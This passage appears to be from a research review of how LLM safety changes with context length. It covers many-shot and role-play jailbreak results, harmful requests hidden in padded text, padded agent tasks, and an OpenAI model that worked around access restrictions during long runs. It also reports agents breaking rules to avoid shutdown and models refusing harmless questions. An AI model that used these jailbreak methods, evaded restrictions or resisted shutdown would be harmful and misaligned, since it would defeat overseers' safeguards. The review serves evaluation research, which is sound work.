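At 128,000 tokens, the number of shots hardly matters. The rate rebounds with either 128 shots or 2,048, so the rebound evidently depends on length. Results with the number of shots fixed at 128 also support this: the rate is 68% at 8,000 tokens, 4% at 32,000 and 88% at 128,000.

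Kim and colleagues say that the density of shots changes only the point at which the decline begins. But at 8,000 tokens the rate ranges from 2% to 68% depending on the examples, which is a large effect for a tester who has to approve a model at that length. The short examples also had much shorter answers, so the cause may be their content rather than their number.

The content of the examples clearly mattered in a later study of newer models. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested four models on 1,404 harmful requests, each preceded by 4 to 128 examples presented as earlier turns of a conversation. In some examples an assistant fulfilled a harmful request, and in others it answered a harmless one. When the number of examples was held constant, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B generally complied more as the share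 of harmful examples rose. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied, whatever the mix.

Dai and Patel found that adding harmless examples made Llama and Gemma safer, even though it lengthened the prompt. Their coefficients imply that 31 harmless examples roughly halve the odds of compliance in both models. They found no significant effect in OLMo and a very small increase in compliance in GPT-OSS.

With the role-play jailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled 22% of requests after 8 harmless examples and none after 8 harmful ones in Kim's tests, the reverse of the earlier result. The jailbreak may explain the reversal. Harmful examples could make a model more likely to detect an attack that is already under way, whereas in an ordinary conversation they mainly set a precedent for complying.

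### Checking the three phases

The first of the toxicologists' checkpoints is chance. Fifty requests give a standard error of 7.1 percentage points at a true rate of 50% and 4.2 points at 10%. Shuffling the examples five times doesn't reduce these errors much, because the requests stay the same. The paper's standard deviations measure only variation between runs. A score of 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of 5.8%, so none of these tests could show that a model meets a 1% limit.

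The changes in Llama-3.1-70B are nevertheless far too large to be due to chance. With the role-play jailbreak and 250-token shots, its early rise is about 6 standard errors, its decline 7 and its rebound more than 15. Qwen2.5-14B probably has all three phases too, although its rebound is only about seven requests out of 50. The early rise in Qwen2.5-7B is only 1.5 standard errors, and the rebound in Qwen2.5-72B is only about two requests. The two small Llama models have no third phase.

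The rebound fails the checkpoint on single dose groups because it disappears if we remove the longest length. But it is still hard to dismiss, since in Llama-3.1-70B it appears with all three instructions and with most kinds of added text. In another of the paper's datasets, which uses examples about cybersecurity, the model's ASR was 10% at about 79,000 tokens and 98% at 126,000, so most of the increase happened between those lengths. We can't tell from these data whether it was gradual or sudden.

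Grading is a more serious concern. The grader, GPT-4o, was told to treat agreement as a strong sign of harm. A model near the limit of its context window might give a confused response that neither refuses nor helps an attacker, like the empty jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues found. The grader's 96% accuracy was measured on a sample of existing question-answer pairs, which may not resemble such responses. If many of the responses were confused, the rebound would reflect fewer refusals without a matching rise in answers that help an attacker.

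The early weak point is real, but its position probably depends more on the particular examples than on length. At one shot, the main experiment's five runs on Llama-3.1-70B had a standard deviation of about 3 points. In a separate experiment, where each run apparently used a different single example, the standard deviation was 31 points. The main experiment's runs therefore probably all started from the same example, and a different one could have given a very different rate. When Kim and colleagues used examples on one topic at a time, the early peak appeared anywhere from about 130 to 4,000 tokens, depending on the topic.

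A three-phase curve also fails the EFSA reviewers' final checkpoint, because it has three directions and the checkpoint allows only two. The curves for Llama with essays pass every checkpoint that has a counterpart for context length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rise from 4% to 44% is 5 standard errors and the fall to zero is 6. Without the peak at 8,192 tokens, the rates on either side are still 30% and 33%, so the bend doesn't depend on one length. These curves are better evidence of a non-monotonic response than the three phases that the paper emphasizes.

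### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the metric, since the negative log-probability of a harmful response can fall while a model keeps refusing. But attack success rates on Claude 2.0 also rose steadily, so the metric can't explain all of the disagreement.

The instruction probably matters more. The standard prompts in Anil and colleagues' study contained only the shots and the final request, and the closest match in the later study is the ordinary instruction. With that instruction, the open models' failure rates stayed low and then, in some models, rose. The early rise and fall appeared only when a jailbreak came first, so that curve reflects the combined effect of the jailbreak and the many-shot attack.

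The studies also used different models and examples. Anil's team used a model without harmlessness training to write new examples, while Kim's team took most of its examples from public datasets, which may have been in newer models' training data. Meta had also trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot prompts.

Formatting may explain the largest gap between results for the same model. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 44% to 46% of one set of harmful requests at 48 shots. In Kim and colleagues' tests, with the ordinary instruction, it failed on none at 32 or 64 shots. Ackerman and Panickssery marked the turns of the fake conversation with the model's own special tokens. When they substituted made-up labels, the failure rate on all three sets of harmful requests fell to 1% or less. Kim and colleagues labeled the turns with the words "User" and "Assistant", apparently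 as plain text, which may have been as ineffective as the made-up labels. With Claude 2.0, however, changing the labels made the attack, if anything, more effective.

### Which tests would have missed each phase

The role-play results for Llama-3.1-70B show how much a tester's conclusion can depend on a few choices about length. Each row of the table uses rates measured with 250-token shots.

| Lengths tested, in tokens of examples | ASR | What the tester would see | What the tester would miss |
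|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4,000 and 128,000 | 3%, 0%, 88% | A failure only at the longest length | The early weak point |
| 500 and 128,000 | 49%, 88% | A steady rise | The decline |
| 500, 4,000 and 64,000 | 49%, 0%, 4% | A failure only in short prompts | The rebound |
| 0, 2,000, 16,000 and 64,000 | 3%, 4%, 1%, 4% | A low, nearly flat rate | Both ranges of failure |

The last row is the most worrying because the model would pass four tests spread over most of its context window with a limit of 10%, although it fulfills about half of the requests at 500 tokens and nearly nine in ten at 128,000.

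Testing only the shortest and longest prompts would reveal the failure in Llama-3.1-70B but not in the smaller Llama models. With harmful examples, Llama-3.2-3B scored 6% with no shots, 36% at 500 tokens and 0% at 128,000 tokens. With essays, Llama-3.1-8B scored 4% at 512 tokens and 0% at 131,072, but exceeded 10% at all five tested lengths from 2,048 to 32,768.

Both of those failures required a jailbreak instruction. With the ordinary instruction and harmful examples, a single test at 128,000 tokens would have caught every one of the six larger models that exceeded 10% at any tested length.

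## Safety results with padding and long documents

People rarely fill a prompt with hundreds of harmful examples, but they often give a model a long document and ask about it. When researchers add documents or harmless padding to a request, safety usually falls at first, then levels off or keeps falling. A few models may partly recover at longer lengths, but most tests used too few lengths or requests to tell.

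### Explicit and implied requests

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. They presented each request with no surrounding text (0k), then within 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of text from books. In one condition, the input stated the request word for word. In three others, called single-hop, chain and multi-hop, the model had to infer the request by combining scattered fragments. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question.

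With explicit requests, the models' average safety score was 100% with no padding, 96% with 16,000 tokens of padding and 95% with 64,000. With implied requests, the scores were 55.6%, 43.2% and 41.9%. Implying the request instead of stating it lowered the score by 44 points even without padding, and adding 64,000 tokens of padding lowered it by another 14. A short test with implied requests would have found most of this drop.

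Gemini 3 Flash accounts for more than half of the 15 models' average drop in score on explicit requests. Its score fell from 100% without padding to 72%, and then to 55% with 64,000 tokens of book text around the same requests. Ten of the other models still scored at least 97% at that length.

Some of those high scores may include requests that the model overlooked. As a control, Fu and colleagues gave GPT-oss-20b harmless tasks arranged in the same way. When the text stated the task outright, the model identified it 95% of the time at 0k, 90% at 16k and 75% at 64k. Its safety score for explicit harmful requests at 64k was 99%, but since it missed a quarter of the harmless tasks at that length, it probably missed some harmful ones too.

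How much a model reasons before answering also matters more in long inputs, so a short test can miss the effect. With implied requests and no padding, GPT-oss-120b scored 91% at medium reasoning effort and 92% at high effort. At 64k, it scored 40% at medium effort and 63% at high effort.

### Changes of direction in individual models

Fifteen models and three implied conditions give 45 curves. Fu and colleagues do not analyze the shapes of these curves, so the counts below are new calculations from the scores in their main results table.

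| Pattern across 0k, 16k and 64k | Number of curves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety never rises | 20 | GPT-oss-120b, single-hop: 91%, 67%, 44% |
| Safety is lowest at 16k | 18 | GPT-5.1, single-hop: 77%, 58%, 74% |
| Safety rises at both steps | 4 | Qwen3-Next, multi-hop: 29%, 61%, 64% |
| Safety is highest at 16k | 3 | Qwen3-Next, chain: 47%, 64%, 48% |

The 18 curves with a low point in the middle are weak evidence that failure rates rise and then fall. Of the 37 curves that fell between 0k and 16k, 18 then rose, 17 fell further and two stayed the same. We would expect about the same split if safety dropped between 0k and 16k and then stayed level, with random variation moving individual scores up or down.

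The size of the rises is more informative than their number. With 100 requests at each length, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 50% is about 7 points. GPT-5.1's 16-point rise in the single-hop condition is 2.4 standard errors, and none of the other 17 rises after 16k is larger than two. Even if safety had not changed after 16k in any of the 37 curves, a rise as large as GPT-5.1's would appear somewhere in the table about a quarter of the time.

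GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are still worth testing again, because both were least safe at 16k in all three conditions. Averaged over the conditions, GPT-5.1's score fell from 72% to 50% at 16k and then rose to 61%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 85% to 71% and then rose to 78%. The rises are 2.9 and 2.2 standard errors if we treat all 300 responses at each length as independent. But the same 100 requests appear in each condition, so the responses aren't fully independent, and the figure for GPT-5.1 could be as low as 1.6.

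Fu and colleagues ran a larger test with all 520 AdvBench requests, but on three other models. It retested only one of the 18 curves with a low point at 16k. That curve was MiniMax-M2 in the chain condition, which had scored 69%, 50% and 56%. With 520 requests it scored 63.8%, 48.2% and 46.5%, so it no longer rose after 16k. All nine implied curves in the larger test fell at both steps, as did all six in a separate test of the two GPT-oss models on HarmBench requests.

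Chen and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of dilution for guardrails, but none of these results do. The step from 0k to 16k also makes two changes at once, lengthening the input and putting the harmful material inside a document for the first time.

### What paired data would add

The calculation above treats the responses at 16k and 64k as coming from two unrelated sets of requests. But each request appears at both lengths, so a tester with the individual results can compare each request's results at 16k and 64k.

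Let b be the number of requests the model handled safely at 64k but not at 16k, and c the number handled safely at 16k but not at 64k. With n requests, the share handled safely rises by (b − c)/n from 16k to 64k, with a standard error of √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Requests with the same outcome at both lengths do not add to the error.

In the multi-hop condition, GPT-5.1's score rose from 40% to 52%. Many combinations of b and c could produce that 12-point rise, and some would make it much stronger evidence than others.

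| Became safe (b) | Became unsafe (c) | Standard error | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 3.2 points | 3.7 |
| 22 | 10 | 5.5 points | 2.2 |
| 31 | 19 | 7.0 points | 1.7 |

The unpaired comparison roughly assumes the numbers in the last row. The same requests are usually easy or hard for a model to refuse at different lengths, so the real numbers are probably closer to one of the first two rows. Paired data could show that several of the apparent recoveries are real. They would also identify the requests whose results changed, so a tester could read them.

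Fu and colleagues used a paired method to estimate the gap between explicit and implied requests at each length. They drew 10,000 random samples of the 100 requests, keeping all the results for each request together. The gap was 44.4 points at 0k and 52.6 at both longer lengths, but they caution that the intervals around these figures do not by themselves establish that the gap grew. Applying the same method to the difference between 16k and 64k for each model would show whether the recoveries are real.

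### When an incomplete answer counts as safe

Even a statistically solid recovery might not mean that the model refused more often. The grader scored each response from 1 to 5, and Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if it scored 5, meaning that it completely fulfilled the request. They counted a 4 as safe, although that score is for responses that contain prohibited content but do not directly do what the user wanted.

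The following invented breakdown reproduces GPT-5.1's single-hop scores without any change in refusals.

| Responses out of 100 | 16k | 64k |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 50 | 50 |
| Incomplete answers | 8 | 24 |
| Complete answers | 42 | 26 |
| Safety score | 58% | 74% |

This is the falling side of the harm curve, where a model completes fewer harmful tasks because it has become less capable. It may miss one of the fragments in a longer text, as Shah and colleagues suspected Qwen2.5 missed requests in the middle of its input. This is an improvement if the test measures how much help an attacker gets, but not if it measures safety training, which works no better than before. A more capable successor might complete the missing steps.

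The harmless control tasks provide some evidence against this explanation. When fragments implied a harmless task, GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash identified it 95% to 100% of the time at every length. But the control did not include GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, and identifying a task is easier than completing it. All the control results are multiples of 5%, so each condition may have had only 20 tasks. A model that identifies all 20 could still have a true accuracy of 86%.

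Responses that are neither refusals nor clearly harmful are common in safety tests. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a refusal detector and a safety classifier disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 responses to harmful prompts. In 92% of those cases, or almost a tenth of all responses, the classifier rated the response safe although it was not an explicit refusal. A tester can avoid the ambiguity by reporting refusals, incomplete answers and complete answers separately at each length. Hadeliya and colleagues had a similar problem with padded agent tasks, because an agent could refuse midway and still earn partial credit.

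The grader received only the original request and the response, so difficulty grading long inputs is unlikely to have caused a recovery. Three graders also gave identical scores more than 96% of the time, but they all used the same scale, so their agreement does not show that a response scoring below 5 is harmless.

### Documents related to the request

Book text is unrelated to most harmful requests, whereas a real user's document usually concerns the question, as do the web texts in Lu and colleagues' LongSafety benchmark. The researchers varied the document length for 200 items whose documents were longer than 8,000 words. They made the shorter versions by splitting each document into 100-word paragraphs, having GPT-4o mini rate each paragraph's relevance to the safety topic, and keeping the most relevant ones.

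The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the documents grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe when the researchers added the first 500 words, but hardly changed after that. For these two models, a test with no document would have been misleading, but a test with a 500-word document (about 670 tokens) would have predicted the results for documents more than ten times as long.

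In this experiment, relevance falls as length grows, because the first 500 words are the most relevant and each later addition is less so. GPT-4o's scores stayed level, which could mean that length has no effect, or that extra length makes the model less safe while the lower average relevance makes it safer. The Llama models kept getting less safe as text was added, so the drop in relevance did not protect them.

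A second experiment, with 400 items, varied the documents' content but not their length. All four models were least safe with a relevant document, and about equally safe with random words and with documents on other safety topics. Content made less difference for the Llama models than for the GPT-4o models, which fits the first experiment.

Lu and colleagues mainly compare instructions alone with instructions plus a full document, and this comparison exaggerates the effect of adding a document. When they gave the model a document, they tried the instruction both before and after it and counted the item as safe only if both responses were safe. An instruction without a document needed only one safe response. If a model responds safely with probability s each time and its two responses are independent, both are safe with probability s², so the square root of the reported score gives s.

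| Model | Instruction alone | With a document, both responses safe | Estimated rate for one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 63.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 44.8% |

The scoring rule could explain all of Mixtral's loss and most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. A model's two responses to the same item probably tend to agree, so the rates in the last column are likely too high and the real losses are likely larger. Even using these rates, 14 of the 16 models were less safe with a document by more than two standard errors.

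### How much short-context safety carries over

Short tests give some indication of how models compare on long inputs. In LongSafety, the models' rankings with and without a document have a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared their long-context ranking in *LongSafetyBench* with a public leaderboard of short-context safety. For the nine models on both lists, the correlation works out at 0.47, which could be chance with so few models. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first on short contexts but sixth on long ones, while Llama-3.1-70B rose from seventh to third.

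Safety training on short inputs partly carries over to long ones. In a revised version of the paper, Huang and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on either short-context or long-context safety data, then tested them on LongSafetyBench. Short-context training raised the share of safe responses from 43.2% to 50.4% for Llama and from 51.4% to 59.1% for Qwen. Long-context training raised it to 54.5% for Llama and 63.7% for Qwen. For both models, the improvement from short-context training was a little under two thirds of the improvement from long-context training.

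Long-context training does not always make a model safer on tasks it wasn't trained on. In the first version of the paper, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on four of the benchmark's ten tasks, and its average share of safe responses rose from 38% to 74%. Several tasks outside the training data also improved. But on another untrained task, which tests whether a model recommends an improper method it has read about, safe responses fell from 62% to 51%.

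The team also tried different limits on input length. Safe-response scores stayed mostly flat as they raised the limit from 32,000 tokens to 64,000 and 128,000. This is limited evidence about long inputs, because raising the limit changes only the items that the lower limit had cut short. In the benchmark's first version, three of the ten tasks, making up 30% of the questions, had no text longer than about 17,000 words, or 22,000 tokens.

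In an earlier experiment, Huang and colleagues put irrelevant text before short safety questions and found that Llama 2's scores fell as the text got longer. To do this, they had extended the model's context window to 16,000 tokens, and the extension may have contributed to the decline.

LongSafetyBench and Fu's test also give opposite scores to a model that misses the harmful content. In one LongSafetyBench task, the researchers hide a harmful statement in a long text and ask the model about it. If the model replies that the text contains no such statement, it gets no credit for safety. In Fu's test, a model that overlooks the harmful request counts as safe. If a model overlooks more as its input grows, its safety score will tend to fall on the LongSafetyBench task and rise on Fu's test.

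### Refusing harmless questions

Longer inputs can make a model refuse more as well as less. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models excerpts from an invented reference book, from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens long, and asked about the book's contents. Some questions contained a false statement, such as the wrong width for a star, and asked the model to confirm it. The model could correct the statement, agree with it (sycophancy) or decline to answer. Other questions asked for facts the book did not contain, to see whether the model would make them up (fabrication).

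The table shows how often each model declined to answer the questions with false statements.

| Model | 2k | 16k | 64k | 128k | 256k | 512k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 0% | 12.5% | 36.2% | – | – |
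| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 15.4% | – | – |

All five models declined more often at their longest length than at their shortest, but only Haiku's rate rose at every step. Sonnet 5's rate fell by 10 points between 64k and 128k before rising sharply. That fall is 2.5 standard errors if we count all 240 responses at each length. But those responses came from only 20 questions, each asked several times, and the questions changed from one length to the next. If we count questions instead, the fall is only 0.7 standard errors. To guard against this, Eliav also asked a fixed set of 20 questions at every length and reports that the rates still rose overall.

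These refusals are of harmless questions, so they make the model less useful and do not show that it recognizes harm better. They could still look like an improvement in a safety test, because a model that declines 90% of questions about a long document will probably decline many harmful ones too.

Haiku doesn't seem to be cautious on every task. At 64k, it declined 70% of Eliav's false-premise questions but completely fulfilled 21% to 44% of the implied harmful requests in Fu's test, depending on the condition. A model's refusal rate on one kind of long input is therefore a poor guide to its refusal rate on another.

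Sycophancy stayed low, at no more than 8.3% for any combination of model, length and text format. Fabrication never occurred in 5,760 responses. But declining to answer counted as correct on the fabrication questions, so a model that had stopped answering would also have had a perfect score. Eliav acknowledges that the test can't distinguish such a model from one that answers without fabricating.

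*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* found much more fabrication, using questions about people or things that did not exist in the documents. No model had a fabrication rate below 10% at 200,000 tokens. Most models' rates rose with length, but three had lower rates at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. Each figure uses the model's best settings at that length, so a change between lengths may partly reflect different settings.

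*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) includes a larger reversal, in which Qwen3-Next-80B made up answers to 40.9% of such questions at 32,000 tokens, 9.6% at 128,000 and 15.2% at 200,000. The initial drop is very large, but the later rise of 5.6 points would exceed two standard errors only with about 275 or more questions at each length. A version of the same model also became safer between 0k and 16k in all three of Fu's implied conditions, so a short test can make a model look worse than it is on longer inputs.

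### Classifying the curves

To classify these results, we count a change as real if it exceeds two standard errors. A curve is bent if it has real changes in both directions, monotonic if it has a real change and never moves the other way, and flat if there is no real change between any two lengths. It is undecidable if it has a real change in one direction and a smaller one in the other that could be chance, or if the tests covered only two lengths. Where the researchers published only a graph or a description, we base the label on their account.

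| Result | Lengths tested | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, explicit requests, 15 curves | 3 | 10 flat, 4 monotonic, 1 undecidable |
| Fu and colleagues, implied requests, 45 curves | 3 | 18 monotonic, 13 flat, 12 undecidable, 2 bent |
| Lu and colleagues, instruction with and without a document | 2 | Undecidable |
| Lu and colleagues, longer documents, Llama 3.1 | Several | Monotonic |
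| Lu and colleagues, longer documents, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Several | Monotonic, with nearly all of the change by 500 words |
| Huang and colleagues, higher input limits | 3 | Mostly flat |
| Huang and colleagues, irrelevant text, Llama 2 | Several | Monotonic |
| Eliav, refusal of false-premise questions | 4 to 6 | Monotonic for Claude Haiku 4.5, undecidable for the other four |
| Eliav, sycophancy and fabrication | 4 to 6 | Flat |
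| Fabrication by Qwen3-Next-80B | 3 | Undecidable |

Two curves change direction, GPT-5.1's in the single-hop condition and Qwen3-Next's in the chain condition, and they bend in opposite directions. The evidence for calling Fu's results "flat" is weak, because a test with 100 requests at each length can miss a difference of up to 14 points. The monotonic curves could also change direction between the tested lengths, particularly in the wide gap between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.

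None of Fu's implied curves shows a failure window between two safe lengths, since the best score at any length was only 93%. GPT-5.1 with explicit requests comes closest, failing on none of 100 at 0k, two at 16k and none at 64k. Under a 1% limit on failures, it would pass at 0k, fail at 16k and pass at 64k, but two failures in 100 are too few to distinguish from chance.

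## Agents and long conversations

Researchers set the input length when they pad a prompt or attach a document, but an agent's context length depends partly on what the agent does. Each tool call adds a result to the context, so an agent that retries a failed step ends up with a longer context than one that finishes quickly or refuses. Similarly, a model's refusal can lengthen a conversation, because the user may rephrase the request and try again.

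An agent's behavior affects the length of its run, and the length may also affect its behavior. Suppose an agent immediately refuses half of a set of harmful tasks and completes the other half in 20 steps each. Harmful behavior would appear only in the long runs, even if length had no effect on the agent. Padding the context avoids this problem because the tester sets the length before the agent does anything. However, a context full of random tokens doesn't resemble one full of the agent's own work.

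### Padded agent tasks

Hadeliya and colleagues padded the easiest version of each of AgentHarm's 44 public tasks, so that any failures would come from the padding rather than the task's difficulty. The table gives their results when the padding was random tokens placed after the task.

| Model and context window | Refusal of harmful tasks | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, 1 million tokens | About 5% without padding, nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens, lower again at 800,000 | By 200,000 tokens, the harm score fell to a third of its starting level and the score on harmless tasks halved; performance was worse still at 800,000 |
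| DeepSeek-V3.1, 128,000 tokens | Fell slightly, then jumped near the end of the window | The harm score rose up to 50,000 tokens, then returned to about its starting level |
| GPT-5, 400,000 tokens | High at every length up to 150,000 | The harm score started low and fell slightly |
| Grok 4 Fast, 2 million tokens | About 80% without padding, much lower at 200,000 | Collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, even on harmless tasks |

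The paper gives inconsistent refusal rates for Grok 4 Fast with 200,000 tokens of padding. The rate is about 10% in the abstract, but according to the results section it halved, which would leave it at about 40%. By that length, the model's score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero, so it could hardly have done much harm. A tester who measured only refusals would miss this and, on either figure, conclude that the model had become far more dangerous.

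GPT-4.1-nano's rise in refusals is about 4 standard errors, counting each task once. The later fall depends entirely on the test at 800,000 tokens, so it would fail the check toxicologists use for results that depend on a single outlying dose group. Only refusals changed direction, and the harm score shows no sign of turning back up because the model kept losing capability.

The harm formula, (1 − refusal) × capability, separates the effects of refusal and capability on GPT-4.1-nano's harm score. Between no padding and 200,000 tokens, the share of tasks the model did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%, which alone would have cut the score to 63% of its starting level. The score fell to about 33% of its starting level, so capability must have fallen to roughly 53% of its own. This is close to the drop on harmless tasks, where the model's score halved from 80% to 40%. The calculation is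 approximate because tasks refused midway receive partial credit.

DeepSeek-V3.1 comes closest to an inverted U in completed harm. Its score on harmless tasks fell by only 10 percentage points, so lost capability probably wasn't the main reason the harm score came back down. Refusals fell slightly and then jumped, which could explain both the rise and the later fall in harm. But the evidence is weak, because with 44 tasks the standard error of a score can be as large as 7.5 points. An inverted U also appeared in several of the eight harm categories, but each category has only five or six tasks.

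All four models date from 2025, and newer models keep their abilities at much longer context lengths, so the lengths where these rises and falls occur are probably out of date.

The position and type of padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast degraded more slowly when the padding came before the task, perhaps because the instructions were then closer to the point where the model had to act. In a real run, the task usually comes first and tool results pile up after it, which is closer to the condition in which these models degraded faster. GPT-4.1-nano's scores on harmful tasks were highest with fiction as padding, then related articles, then random tokens, and lowest with a list of other tasks it was supposed to ignore.

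### Refusal or confusion

A model that declines a harmful task after 200,000 random tokens may not have recognized the harm. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Grok 4 Fast also refused some harmless tasks, and in Eliav's tests on long reference books, some models readily declined harmless questions as their input grew.

Harmless tasks serve as a control. Suppose, for illustration, that padding raises refusals of harmful tasks from 5% to 40%. If refusals of harmless tasks also rise, from 0% to 35%, the model has become less willing to do tasks in general. If they stay at 0%, the model still distinguishes harmful tasks from harmless ones. The hosting companies' filters could also produce refusals, which the researchers could not separate from the models' own.

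The timing of a refusal also matters, because an agent may search for information or send a message before it declines the rest of a harmful task. These delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with padding, especially in Grok 4 Fast. A refusal rate counts them as successes even if an early step has already caused harm.

### Failures that short tests missed

The clearest case for testing long runs comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes the limited internal use of a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Staff saw unwanted behavior that the company's existing deployment evaluations had not captured. The model sometimes worked around access restrictions, and some sequences of steps led to outcomes nobody would have approved, although each step looked acceptable on its own.

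OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can stop it. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehavior. It judged everything they missed to be low-severity, and restored limited access.

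OpenAI concluded that an evaluation should reflect the range and length of the runs a model will make in real use. This is good evidence against extrapolating from short tests, but it doesn't show whether the trend in risk changes at a particular length. OpenAI gives no failure rates at different lengths, so the risk could rise steadily, level off or fall again in the longest runs.

The incidents also don't show that a long context caused the failures. In one case, the model spent an hour looking for a way past a restriction, where earlier models had given up. Its persistence both lengthened the run and led to the failure. Adding an hour's worth of text to a short test would not reproduce the failure, because the model needs the time and opportunity to keep trying.

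OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported progress. The company had built a set of difficult long conversations from real-world scenarios and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new GPT-5 model scored 91%. The two sets contain different conversations, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model was safer in longer ones.

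OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further gains in long conversations where the risk becomes clear only gradually. Safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, we can't tell how often the model still fails. A 50% relative improvement could raise the rate of safe responses from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI has also described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. This evidence supports the claim that safety can decline in long conversations and that training can reduce the decline, but it doesn't show how safety changes as conversations get longer.

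### Survivorship

A tester might look for that shape by recording the turn at which each run fails. But a failure often ends the run, so later turns contain only the runs that haven't failed yet. This survivorship bias can make an agent look safer as its context grows.

In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put ten models in simulated dilemmas where breaking an ethical rule would help the agent complete its task or avoid being shut down. At each turn, the agent chose one of six tools. One tool ended the run acceptably, another ended it with a serious violation, and the other four were intermediate steps. Each model made 400 runs.

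In the first turn, agents often committed the violation that ended a run, and in turns 3 to 5 it made up 40% to 48% of their choices. From turn 6, they chose both the violation and the other ending much less often. In turns 10 to 15, 50% to 65% of their choices were a harmless intermediate step. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a change from active violations to stalling.

Most runs had already ended by turn 5, so the fall after that doesn't show that agents became safer as their contexts grew. The agents in the remaining runs had chosen neither ending, so it isn't surprising that they kept putting off the decision. Overall violation rates also ranged from 22% to 98% across models, and the models that violated the rules quickly would have contributed little to the later turns.

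A better measure is the hazard, the chance of failing at a given turn among runs that have reached it. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which studies how long models stick to correct answers under pressure, defines it as

h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t, X),

where T is the turn of the first failure and X is what has happened in the conversation so far. If failure is the only way for a run to end, the share that has failed by turn t is

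1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

This cumulative share can only rise or stay level, whereas the hazard can move in either direction.

The hazard is still subject to survivorship bias. Suppose half of an agent's runs have a constant 40% chance of failing at each turn and the other half have a constant 2% chance.

| Turn | High-risk share of remaining runs | Hazard at this turn | Runs failed so far |
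|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 21.0% | 21% |
| 3 | 27% | 12.4% | 42% |
| 5 | 12% | 6.7% | 51% |
| 10 | 1% | 2.5% | 59% |

The hazard falls by almost 90% because the high-risk runs fail and drop out, even though no run becomes safer. The low figure is correct and useful for someone monitoring a run that has reached turn 10, but it would mislead a tester who wants to know how conversation length affects the agent.

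Real data show a similar early peak. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 trials based on the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. Agents from eight model families had up to 20 chances to take the smaller reward, which ended the run. They took it at the first step in 6.2% of trials and eventually in 17.6%. After the first step, the hazard averaged only about 0.7% per step. Taking the smaller reward isn't harmful here, so the experiment is evidence about timing, not safety.

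Survivorship probably explains part of that drop. The odds of taking the reward at any step were more than eight times as high for agents with a child persona as for those with an adult one, so agents with impulsive personas would have left early.

But survivorship can't explain every pattern in the results. Two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, had a second peak late in the run. If each run's risk stays constant, dropping the riskiest runs can only lower the hazard, so a real late peak means something changed during the run. The agents may have been reacting to the step number, which Bogdanov and colleagues showed them at every turn, rather than to the length of the context.

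### Allowing more turns

Some benchmarks run the same tasks with different limits on the number of turns. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents in workplace scenarios, with a simulated user who sometimes pushed for a prohibited action. The table shows, for four of the models, the share of runs that ended in an unsafe action.

| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full run |
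|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% |
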